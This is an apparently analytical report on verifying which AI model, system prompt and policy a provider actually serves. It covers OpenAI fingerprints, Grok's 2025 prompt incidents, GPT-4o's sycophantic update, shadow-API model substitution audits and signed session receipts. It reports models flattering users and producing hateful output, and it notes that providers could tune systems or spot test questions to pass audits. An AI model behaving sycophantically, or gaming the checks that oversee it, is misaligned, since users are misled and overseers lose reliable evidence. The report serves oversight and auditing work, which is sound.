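An unbound claim does not support the second assertion, even when the first is true. Binding does not make a claim true, either. OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench scores for Astra would still have been wrong if the company had attached them to a stable identifier.

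The distinction helps explain a failed replication. A researcher who repeats a published test and gets a different result would normally suspect an error in the original or a difference in method. If the claim is unbound, the provider may also have changed the system, and the researcher can't rule that out.

An evaluation result can depend on which company hosts the model. Azure by default puts a content filter around OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a refusal rate measured at one may not hold at the other. Hosts can also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, which can change its answers. Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model, but the other six hosts do not. A customer comparing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at Together AI and Groq therefore knows the precision only at Together AI. Hosts also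 retire models on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer.

What belongs in *S* depends on the claim. If the hospital claims that the same input always gives exactly the same letter, the type of chip matters because rounding can differ between chips. If the claim is about how often the model refuses dangerous requests, a new chip will probably make no difference. Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but their definition includes no general test of what is material, so the hospital would have to decide that for each claim.

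### Replicate's hashed versions

Among the nine providers and seven hosts, Abraham and Bucknall found only one company, Replicate, that identifies models the way Git identifies commits. Replicate hosts models from many developers and gives each version an identifier derived from a hash of its content. Unlike a Git branch name, which moves to newer work, a hash of the content can't move.

In Replicate's *Model versions*, the company explains that authors publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update other software that it depends on. The identifier therefore covers more than the weights. It has 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal. A customer puts it in the request, and Replicate returns a version identifier with the result:

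`"version": "5c7d5dc6dd8bf75c1acaa8565735e7986bc5b66206b55cca93cb72c9bf15ccaa"`

If the hospital used such a model, it could write this value into its approval and have its software reject any response with a different value. It would need to save the records itself, because Replicate by default deletes the inputs, outputs and logs of API requests after an hour. The version should remain available, because authors can delete versions only from private models, and only if nobody else has run them.

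Recording the hash doesn't prove which files Replicate ran, so Abraham and Bucknall go a little too far when they conclude that it lets someone later verify that the served files are identical, bit for bit, to the ones they evaluated. The hospital receives a string of characters from Replicate, whose servers do the computing. Unless the hospital can hash the files that are actually running, or has an attestation from the machine, it is trusting Replicate to run the version it reports. Replicate's deletion rules also mention versions that are "overridden" to use another version, which suggests that an identifier may sometimes lead to a different version's files. The hash is still a precise name for a package, and a change of version under the same identifier would contradict the record.

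Customers can call Replicate's "official" models by owner and name, without a hash. Replicate maintains over 100 of these models, including Google's Veo 3, and promises to keep them updated to the latest version. Replicate's *Run all models with the same API endpoint* (2025) announced a single endpoint for official and other models. The request's `version` field accepts either a 64-character identifier or a name such as `black-forest-labs/flux-schnell`, so an inventory that copies this field may not record a version.

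Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate as evidence that providers could bind evaluations to fixed versions if they chose to. This is convincing for weights and packaged code. A service such as ChatGPT has more to record than a single package because it combines a router, several models and filters that change separately.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints reveal

Ristea and Mavroudis tested the `system_fingerprint` field, which looked like a way to record some of this. To keep everything on the customer's side constant, they sent all 69,600 requests from one US account and one network address, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they made 116 measurements for each model name, with 100 requests in each measurement.

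| Model name in the request | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

OpenAI advises developers to treat a new fingerprint as a signal that the underlying system has changed. If a hospital followed this advice, most comparisons would trigger an alarm. When the most common fingerprint appears in a share *p* of responses, the probability that two randomly chosen responses have the same fingerprint is at most *p*. The two fingerprints would therefore differ at least 81% of the time for the model name with the most stable fingerprint in the table, and at least about 93% of the time for `gpt-4.1`.

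A fingerprint seems to carry some information about which snapshot produced a response, though it can't serve as a stable name for the configuration. `gpt-4o` and its August 2024 snapshot had 121 fingerprints in common, 94% of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. `gpt-4.1` overlapped with its dated version in the same way. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with each other or with any other name.

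The variation must come from OpenAI's side, but not necessarily from the weights. OpenAI has no obvious reason to retrain a two-year-old snapshot dozens of times in two months. A more ordinary explanation would be a large group of servers with different chips and software releases. The published results count fingerprints without comparing the answers that came with them, so they don't show whether any of the variation affected what users read.

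If *S* is strictly defined to include hardware and serving code, the dated names look unstable. If *S* contains only weights, the study does not show whether they are stable. A constant fingerprint would not show this either, because OpenAI alone decides what the field reflects and could change a filter or system prompt without changing the value. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it. Outsiders who want evidence about the model's behaviour have to compare its outputs instead.

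### Why providers keep configurations private and change them

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described several defences against prompt injection and withheld others because attackers would adapt to them. An attacker who had the exact wording of a filter could test attacks on a copy until one got through.

Providers also need to repair systems quickly. OpenAI reported that `gpt-5-main` was worse than its predecessor at following the order of priority among instructions, and promised a fix. If OpenAI had to complete a new evaluation and publish a new card before every repair, users would spend longer with the faulty version. OpenAI also relied on being able to act without those steps in 2025, when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. A customer who pins a snapshot loses some of this protection, because a repair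 to the weights will be released under another name.

Capacity is a more routine reason. A provider may move traffic between data centres, replace chips or send users to a smaller model when demand is high. It may also release an update to a small share of users first, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that such changes are part of normal operation and need not involve deception or negligence. Aliases also help customers. DeepSeek kept its old names working so that nobody had to rewrite software on the day of a release.

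These reasons justify keeping the contents private and changing them often better than they justify leaving the changes unrecorded. A provider could publish a commitment to its system prompt and issue a new one whenever the prompt changes. Customers would learn when the prompt changed without seeing its wording. After an emergency repair, the provider could publish the new commitment a day later. Attackers would also learn that something had changed and might start probing, though a short delay would reduce this risk. Abraham and Bucknall, who propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure, expect providers to object to the compliance costs and the exposure to audits.

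Capacity changes are harder to record usefully. If a provider hashed its whole configuration together, every difference between servers would produce a new hash, and the hospital would again have 223 fingerprints it can't interpret. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the filters would be more practical. The hospital could then ignore a new chip, ask about a new filter, and repeat its tests when the weights change.

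## Grok and GPT-4o: unannounced changes to prompts and weights in 2025

In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved three times after changes to its instructions. That April, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and had to withdraw the new version within days. An obvious remedy is to check a hash of the approved system prompt at every session, and these cases show when that would have worked.

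### Four changes to Grok's prompt

On 23 February 2025 a user of X, Musk's social network, posted an instruction from Grok 3's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to the post, which Latin Times (2025) republished, the line was in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Other users had noticed Grok mentioning the instruction in its visible reasoning. TechCrunch replicated the behaviour once, but it had stopped by Sunday morning (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions*, 2025). xAI had only just released Grok 3, so the behaviour can't have lasted much more than a week.

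Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. He also said the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users see its prompts (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. For several hours that day, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company did not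 name the person responsible but said that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and tighten the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported that xAI also promised a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

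Grok's prompt changed twice in early July. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI edited its published instructions, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By 8 July, users had read the new text and accused xAI of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Separately, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code began adding deprecated instructions to the X bot's prompt. The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update, according to its statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* copies in full.

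The first news reports, including Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), said the behaviour appeared to stem from the published edit. The Michigan Public report also noted that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI ran experiments on the instructions and blamed three of the old lines instead. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human, so the bot joined in when threads already contained hate speech.

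xAI's explanation is plausible. The company evidently didn't think the published line was dangerous, since MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in Grok 4's prompt after the apology. But outsiders had no record of the text the bot received that night, so they had to take xAI's word for the cause.

### GPT-4o's five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update changed the model's training, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model was sycophantic and validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

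| Date in 2025 | Weights behind "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Gradual switch to the update | No change reported |
| Late on 27 April | The update | Edited to reduce the flattery |
| 28–29 April | Gradual return to the earlier version, over about 24 hours | OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the edits |

OpenAI followed its own rules when it released the GPT-4o update. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update. It didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users noticed the change, and OpenAI spent the weekend reading their feedback.

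OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name since May 2024. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, researchers who had tested the model a few days before this update couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

### The Grok image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (*Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, Indonesia Tribune, 2026). The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms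 to assess and reduce the risks of their services. A bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action.

The regulators had to work out which system they were investigating. Vergnolle found that xAI offers Grok in three variants and none of X's three annual risk reports assessed any of them. She argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which model version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix.

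A regulator can establish that an image is illegal without a version number, but needs one to find out what the company did. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", which are different failures. If xAI had kept a dated manifest for each version, a filter it had removed would appear in an early manifest and be missing from a later one, while one it had never built would appear in none.

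Neither investigation has produced a published decision. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its inquiry in October, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, describes the outcome of the Commission's case as open. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

### Would a prompt hash have raised an alarm?

Suppose a second employee has to approve every new prompt by signing its hash, and the serving software hashes the prompt it gives the model at the start of each session. The provider compares this hash with the one most recently approved. A customer such as the hospital gets the hash in a signed receipt for the session and compares it with the hash of the version it approved, perhaps months ago.

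| Change | Provider's check | Customer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February: search instruction | Alarm at the first affected session | Alarm at the first affected session |
| Grok, 14 May: political instruction | Alarm soon after 3:15 a.m. | Alarm soon after 3:15 a.m. |
| Grok, early July: published edit | No alarm | Alarm at the first session with the new text |
| Grok, 7 July: old instructions added by code | Alarm soon after 11 p.m. | Alarm soon after 11 p.m. |
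| GPT-4o, 24 April: new weights | No alarm | No alarm |
| GPT-4o, 27 April: prompt repair | No alarm | Alarm at the first session with the repair |
| Grok images | No alarm, unless someone had changed the prompt without approval | Alarm only if the prompt had changed |

Customers monitoring a hash of GPT-4o's system prompt would have missed the harmful change, but would have seen the hash change when OpenAI edited the prompt to repair the problem. A hash of the weights would have changed on 24 April, the first day of the rollout. Customers would then have known to repeat their tests, though the hash would not have shown that the new model was sycophantic.

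In the two unauthorised cases and the July accident, an alarm could have come hours before people noticed from Grok's answers that something was wrong. Ordinary X users would not have checked hashes, so the alarm would have helped them only if xAI acted on it. If an alarm comes at three in the morning, the safest design is probably for the bot to stop answering, or return to the last approved prompt, until someone has investigated the change.

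These results depend on hashing all of the instructions, wherever they come from. The February line was in the search part of the prompt, and in July other code added the text. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* notes that some people suggested the May instruction came in through a peripheral tool. A hash of the main prompt file might have matched in all three cases while Grok followed the extra instructions.

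Hashing the final text creates a practical problem, because Grok's prompt is a template. The published version includes some lines only if search is on and others only if memory is on. Two such switches give four possible correct texts, and ten would give 1,024, before the software fills in dates or names. The provider can instead hash the template and record the switches separately, but then the checker has to trust the software that builds the final prompt from them.

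### Authorised and unauthorised changes

A hash check compares the running prompt with an approved one, so it can expose an insider who changes the prompt without approval. It doesn't flag a bad change that was approved, because that change comes with a valid new hash. OpenAI's managers would have signed the April update, because they had reviewed it and decided to launch it. xAI would presumably have signed the "politically incorrect" line, since xAI itself published it.

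Protection against insiders also depends on who can sign. If the release software automatically approves whatever an employee pushes, the February instruction also gets a valid hash. Similarly, if xAI's software had calculated a new reference value from the new code in the July update, the old instructions would have become part of the approved prompt without anyone reading them. The signer needs to see the complete text with the changes marked, and should not be the person who wrote it.

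Signed approvals would also let outsiders check a company's explanation of an incident. AI Futures Project reports that after the May incident, sceptics asked why xAI had so many rogue employees. If xAI had entered each approval in a public transparency log, a valid entry for the May prompt would have contradicted its statement that the change was unauthorised. A missing entry would have supported the statement, although a manager could have ordered the change verbally.

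### Why a commit on GitHub doesn't show what xAI served

Each change to xAI's public repository has a commit hash, which Git calculates from the files, the previous commit, the author, the date and the message. Anyone who downloads that commit can use the hash to confirm that they have the same text as everyone else. However, Grok's servers don't have to read their instructions from the repository, so xAI could publish one file and run another, and the commit hash would still be correct.

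This happened in July, apparently by accident. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the "not afraid to offend" line and did not find it. People who relied on the repository would have been studying the wrong text during the relevant 16 hours. Willison notes that xAI updated the repository by hand and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have caught text that other code added later.

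A commit's date is weak evidence too, because whoever makes the commit can set it. Willison's archive of Anthropic's prompts, described in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), contains commits that he openly back-dated to match the publication dates. These commits make it easy to compare versions, and their hashes are valid, but they were created after the dates they carry.

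AI Futures Project argues that ordinary corporate law and whistleblower protection would deter most lies about a company's published prompt. This is reasonable for deliberate deception, but it offers less protection against a mistake like July's, when xAI may not have known what text its bot was receiving. An attestation that covers the instructions could link the published text to the running system.

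Asking the chatbot for its prompt isn't a reliable substitute. The May instruction's supposed wording came from Grok, and AI Futures Project warns that Grok may have invented it. Willison describes a similar doubt about Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version. When it seemed to reveal its prompt, it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and repeated that.

### Anthropic's published prompts

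Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, although some news coverage called xAI the first leading AI company to publish its prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI and Anthropic were the only companies among the eight it reviewed that published their system prompts. xAI's repository included the prompts for its bot on X and the text xAI inserts before requests to its API. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, so a hospital that builds on Claude through the API learns nothing about its own configuration from them.

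Anthropic keeps dated copies of old prompts. Its page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026, so readers can see which sentences changed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Willison compared its prompt with Fable 5's. He found a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, and noticed that the rules for ending an abusive conversation were gone from the published text. Fable 5.1 could still describe such rules, and its answer attributed them to a separate block that the software adds for certain features. This is the model's own account and has the same weakness as Grok's, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the published text is partial. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and doesn't publish the versions used in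 other chats.

This states its coverage more clearly than a repository with no record of what is missing. But if the Claude app reported a hash of its full prompt, a user who had web search turned on and checked the hash would find no match on Anthropic's pages, even when every instruction was approved. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a commitment to each of the other versions of the prompt.

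## The shadow API audit: finding substituted models from their answers

Providers have to produce hashes and signed records themselves. Without them, an outsider can still send questions to a service and compare its answers with the real model's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) did this with shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official provider doesn't sell it. Customers use the reseller's credentials and can't see where their requests go.

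The researchers found these services through published research code. They started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 92 projects that called language models through an API. Of these, 21 used a shadow API. They searched GitHub for those APIs' web addresses, then for any new addresses that turned up, until they found no more. This produced 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. The operators of 15 of the services gave no verifiable identity.

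Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services, which it calls A, E and H. It tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in total, and sent the same prompts to the official APIs. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each shadow API, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. If the hospital's software supplier had bought access from one of these resellers, the committee might have approved the assistant based on Google's scores and received a service that got most of these questions wrong.

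Results varied by service and subject. On mathematics and science questions, service E averaged only 2.64 points below the official APIs. A reseller might have caused a low score by swapping the model, limiting its reasoning or cutting off long prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests of the model's identity.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Their test has four steps:

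1. *Choose prompts.* The main version uses 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model has to continue.
2. *Collect answers.* The tester sends each prompt about ten times to a trusted copy of the model and ten times to the endpoint, with the same settings. Repetition matters because the model chooses words partly at random.
3. *Measure the distance.* For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where the characters match. The distance is the average match within the reference set, plus the average within the endpoint's set, minus twice the average between the sets.
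4. *Compare it with chance.* The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. If a random split rarely produces a distance as large as the real one, the test flags the endpoint.

Suppose the hospital asks for three words of advice for a patient with a cold and collects four answers from each side. This example compares words instead of characters to keep the arithmetic short.

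| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| drink more water | get more rest |
| drink more water | get more rest |
| drink more tea | get more sleep |
| drink some water | get some rest |

Two reference answers have 2 matching words on average, and so do two endpoint answers. Between the sets only the middle word ever matches, in 10 of the 16 pairings, so the average is 0.625. This gives

`distance = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.625 = 2.75`

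There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two labelled groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with its labels swapped give a distance of 2.75, and no other gives more than 1. If both sets came from the same source, a distance this large would occur in 2 cases out of 70, or about 3%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the hospital would flag the endpoint. With three answers from each side, even a perfect separation would have a 10% probability, so the test could never flag an endpoint.

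In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models by comparing their answers with those from Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but doesn't identify the model that produced them. A pass is weaker evidence, because in simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected models with compressed weights or watermarked text a median of 77.4% of the time.

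Zhang and colleagues made 66 such comparisons between shadow and official APIs, and 40 found a difference.

### Fingerprinting with LLMmap

Their other test, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), looks for the known model that an endpoint most resembles. Asking for the model's name isn't reliable, because some models were trained on other models' answers and give the wrong name. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identified itself as GPT-3.

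LLMmap instead sends eight queries that tend to bring out differences between models, including questions about the model's training, harmful requests that models refuse in different words, and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network converts the replies into a list of numbers and finds the closest entry in a catalogue of known models. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers given under many system prompts and sampling settings, so that it could recognize a model whichever ones were in use. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

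Zhang and colleagues added newer models to the catalogue. "Distant" in the table means the name matched, but the answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the catalogue entry as the official API's answers.

| Advertised model | Closest match at A | At E | At H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
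| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | Correct, distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model. The strongest case is GPT-4o-mini at service H, where the fingerprint pointed to the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, both Model Equality tests found a difference, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell sharply.

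Other mismatches have more innocent explanations. DeepSeek's change log shows that `deepseek-chat` pointed to V3-0324 until August 2025, so service A may have been running an old version. By the time of the audit, DeepSeek's chat and reasoning names referred to two modes of one model, so a reseller that left reasoning off would produce the mismatch in the last row without changing the weights.

The GLM-4-9B matches are hard to believe. GPT-5's accuracy on the mathematics test fell by only 2.22 to 7.78 points at services A and E, and a model with nine billion parameters could hardly score that close to GPT-5. Those endpoints may have been running another model, but it probably wasn't GLM-4-9B, which was just the nearest entry in the catalogue.

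The 45.83% figure also depends on LLMmap's false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three with substituted models, and measured a rate of 3%. At that rate, LLMmap would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, got 5 false alarms in 16 trials, which would mean seven or eight among 24 honest endpoints. They were promoting a competing test and had adapted LLMmap for the comparison, so their rate may be too high for this audit. Still, 45.83% can't be taken as the share of models that were fake. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof, and don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

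A service can also pass an identity check and still perform poorly. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose medical scores fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money. At service A, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on competition mathematics, yet it passed both the fingerprint check and the Model Equality test on the same questions.

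### Newer tests from 2026

Fang and colleagues designed KBF to catch substituted models without flagging ordinary differences in setup. The tester asks for obscure numbers at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, while other models give different ones. The tester keeps the questions that the reference model answers consistently, then counts how often the endpoint disagrees. KBF caught all 155 substitutions in the main experiment, with no false alarms in 16 trials. It also flagged seven of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models.

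Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tests a model's identity using one-word answers. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner collected answers to ten such requests in four languages from 165 models. With the full set of requests, the test can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. The method doesn't cover models that always reason before answering, including some that a hospital might want to check.

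A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, two rounds of KBF testing caught this 95% of the time only if the cheaper model handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, addresses lower rates by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Partial substitution adds a few such answers, whereas a change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little.

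### Limits of testing from outside

All these tests need a trusted reference. The official API can be the reference for a shadow API, but a hospital that already buys from the official provider has no independent copy of a closed model. It can save answers on the day it approves the assistant and compare later answers with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. This can't show that the provider was serving the model described in the model card on the first day. In a network where many computers should run the same model, each can be checked against the others. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, propose this for Gaia, a network of privately owned machines, assuming that most of their operators are honest.

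Honest servers can also give different answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, and ten pairs differed by an amount within the range for two different models. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran a model on their own server with software meant to keep other requests from affecting the results, but heavy traffic still raised disagreement between repeated answers 8.4-fold. The hospital should therefore repeat its reference measurements at different times of day, or it may mistake the effects of traffic for a change of model.

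The price of these audits is less of an obstacle than it was. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next words, because a slight change to the model alters those odds. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only the answers. A KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has prepared the questions. False alarms may cost the hospital more, because staff would have to investigate each one. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three a year even if nothing changed.

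A provider that recognises the test questions can treat them differently from ordinary requests. Testers can make this harder by writing new questions and mixing them with normal traffic. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider that knows the testing method could adjust a new configuration until it passes. Statistical tests are much better at finding careless or accidental changes than at catching a provider determined to cheat.

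Contracts can also hinder testing. Some providers restrict benchmarking, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying from shadow APIs may have broken the official providers' terms. Pasquini and colleagues advise testers to get explicit permission from an application's owner. Before signing a contract, a hospital could ask for a clause that allows regular identity tests.

### Changed prompts, policies and weights

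Changing the system prompt can alter answers as much as changing the model. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that, on average across its benchmarks, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in answer similarity. The share was 42.9% for mathematics problems with written solutions but only 1.7% for a multiple-choice test. A hospital checking for a changed prompt should therefore use tasks that allow varied wording, such as drafting a letter.

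A tester who knows the approved prompt can use a more direct test. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, which runs the model with the known prompt, gives the live service the same tasks, and compares the two sets of answers by shuffling them, much as Model Equality Testing does. The hospital could do this if it wrote the prompt itself and can call the model directly.

Using two kinds of test can narrow down the cause. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the endpoint served the right model but the role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents varied. KBF raised no alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. Those 29 are false alarms if the tester only cares about the weights, but many may reflect real changes in the answers. If the hospital's assistant passed KBF and failed the equality test, a changed prompt or setting would be a more likely cause than new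 weights. This wouldn't be certain, because the equality test also flagged four of the five models when they had no role prompt or retrieved documents.

All of these tests can miss an instruction that applies only to a few topics. Grok's February instruction about sources that criticised Musk and Trump would have had little effect on a request for a random number or the height of a hill, so a behavioural test could have detected it only with a question on a subject it covered.

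A revised usage policy affects the answers only if the provider also changes the model, prompt or filters, and even then a different refusal rate can have several causes. On one type of jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. An extra filter or weaker reasoning could explain the lower score.

Signed records can supply some of the missing information, but only if someone in the chain agrees to issue them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signatures that tie each API request to its answer. It presents them as a complement to fingerprinting and equality tests, because they don't prove which weights the provider used. A reseller that hides where it sends requests has little reason to issue such signatures. Outside tests still work on its service, and if the service fails one, the hospital has grounds to demand an explanation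 or stop sending it patients' records.

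## Session receipts: binding model, system prompt and policy to one session

A cooperating provider's software can give the hospital a receipt as well as answers to test. The receipt is a signed record that ties one session to hashes of the model, system prompt and policy. Suppose the hospital's assistant now uses an open-weight model that a software supplier runs on its own servers. The supplier has the weight files, so it can hash them.

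### A worked example

1. The hospital's records system opens a session and sends the supplier a random nonce.
2. The supplier's software hashes the model files, the system prompt, the usage policy and the model card. It combines the hashes of the model files into one value.
3. It lists the four hashes in a manifest with the session number, the nonce and the time, and writes the manifest in canonical form.
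4. It hashes the canonical text and signs the hash.
5. The hospital checks the signature and compares each field with the value it expects.

The canonical text might look like this. All the hashes, nonces and signatures in this example are invented and shortened to eight digits.

`{"model":"9b41c7e0","model_card":"5e07a2d4","nonce":"c2d8f613","policy":"71aa30bf","prompt":"3f6c18e9","session":"4182","time":"2026-11-16T08:30:00Z"}`

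The approved prompt includes the sentence "List every medicine with its dose." That evening, someone at the supplier changes it to "List the main medicines." The next session begins the following morning.

| Field | Session 4182 | Session 4183 | Verifier's report on session 4183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9b41c7e0 | 9b41c7e0 | Approved |
| Model card | 5e07a2d4 | 5e07a2d4 | Approved |
| Policy | 71aa30bf | 71aa30bf | Approved |
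| Prompt | 3f6c18e9 | a80b52d7 | **Not the approved prompt** |
| Session | 4182 | 4183 | Expected number |
| Nonce | c2d8f613 | 08e5b94a | Same as the hospital sent |
| Time | 16 November, 08:30 | 17 November, 08:30 | Recent |
| Hash of the manifest | d7135c2e | 46fe901b | Agrees with the manifest's text |
| Signature | e09a44d1 | 7b3c6f85 | Valid |

The hospital now knows that the supplier signed this manifest for this session and that the prompt differs from the one the hospital approved. It can hold back the patient's record until someone has read the new prompt. It needs both texts to find out which sentence changed.

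The hash of the manifest would have changed even if the prompt had not, because every session has a new number, nonce and time. The verifier therefore has to compare the fields separately, unless the supplier adds a second hash that covers only the model, card, policy and prompt. That hash stays the same until one of them changes, so it is convenient to compare with a company's register of approved systems.

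If someone intercepted the manifest and restored the old prompt hash, the signature check would fail. Resending the previous day's manifest would also fail, because it contains the wrong nonce. A mismatch in the model card may only mean that the developer corrected a link, so the hospital could keep the service running while a person reads the new card.

The manifest identifies a session's configuration but not the letters written in it. After each letter, the supplier's software signs a short receipt containing the hashes of the manifest, the request and the letter. If a dispute arises, anyone who has the letter can hash it and look for the matching receipt.

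### What existing designs record

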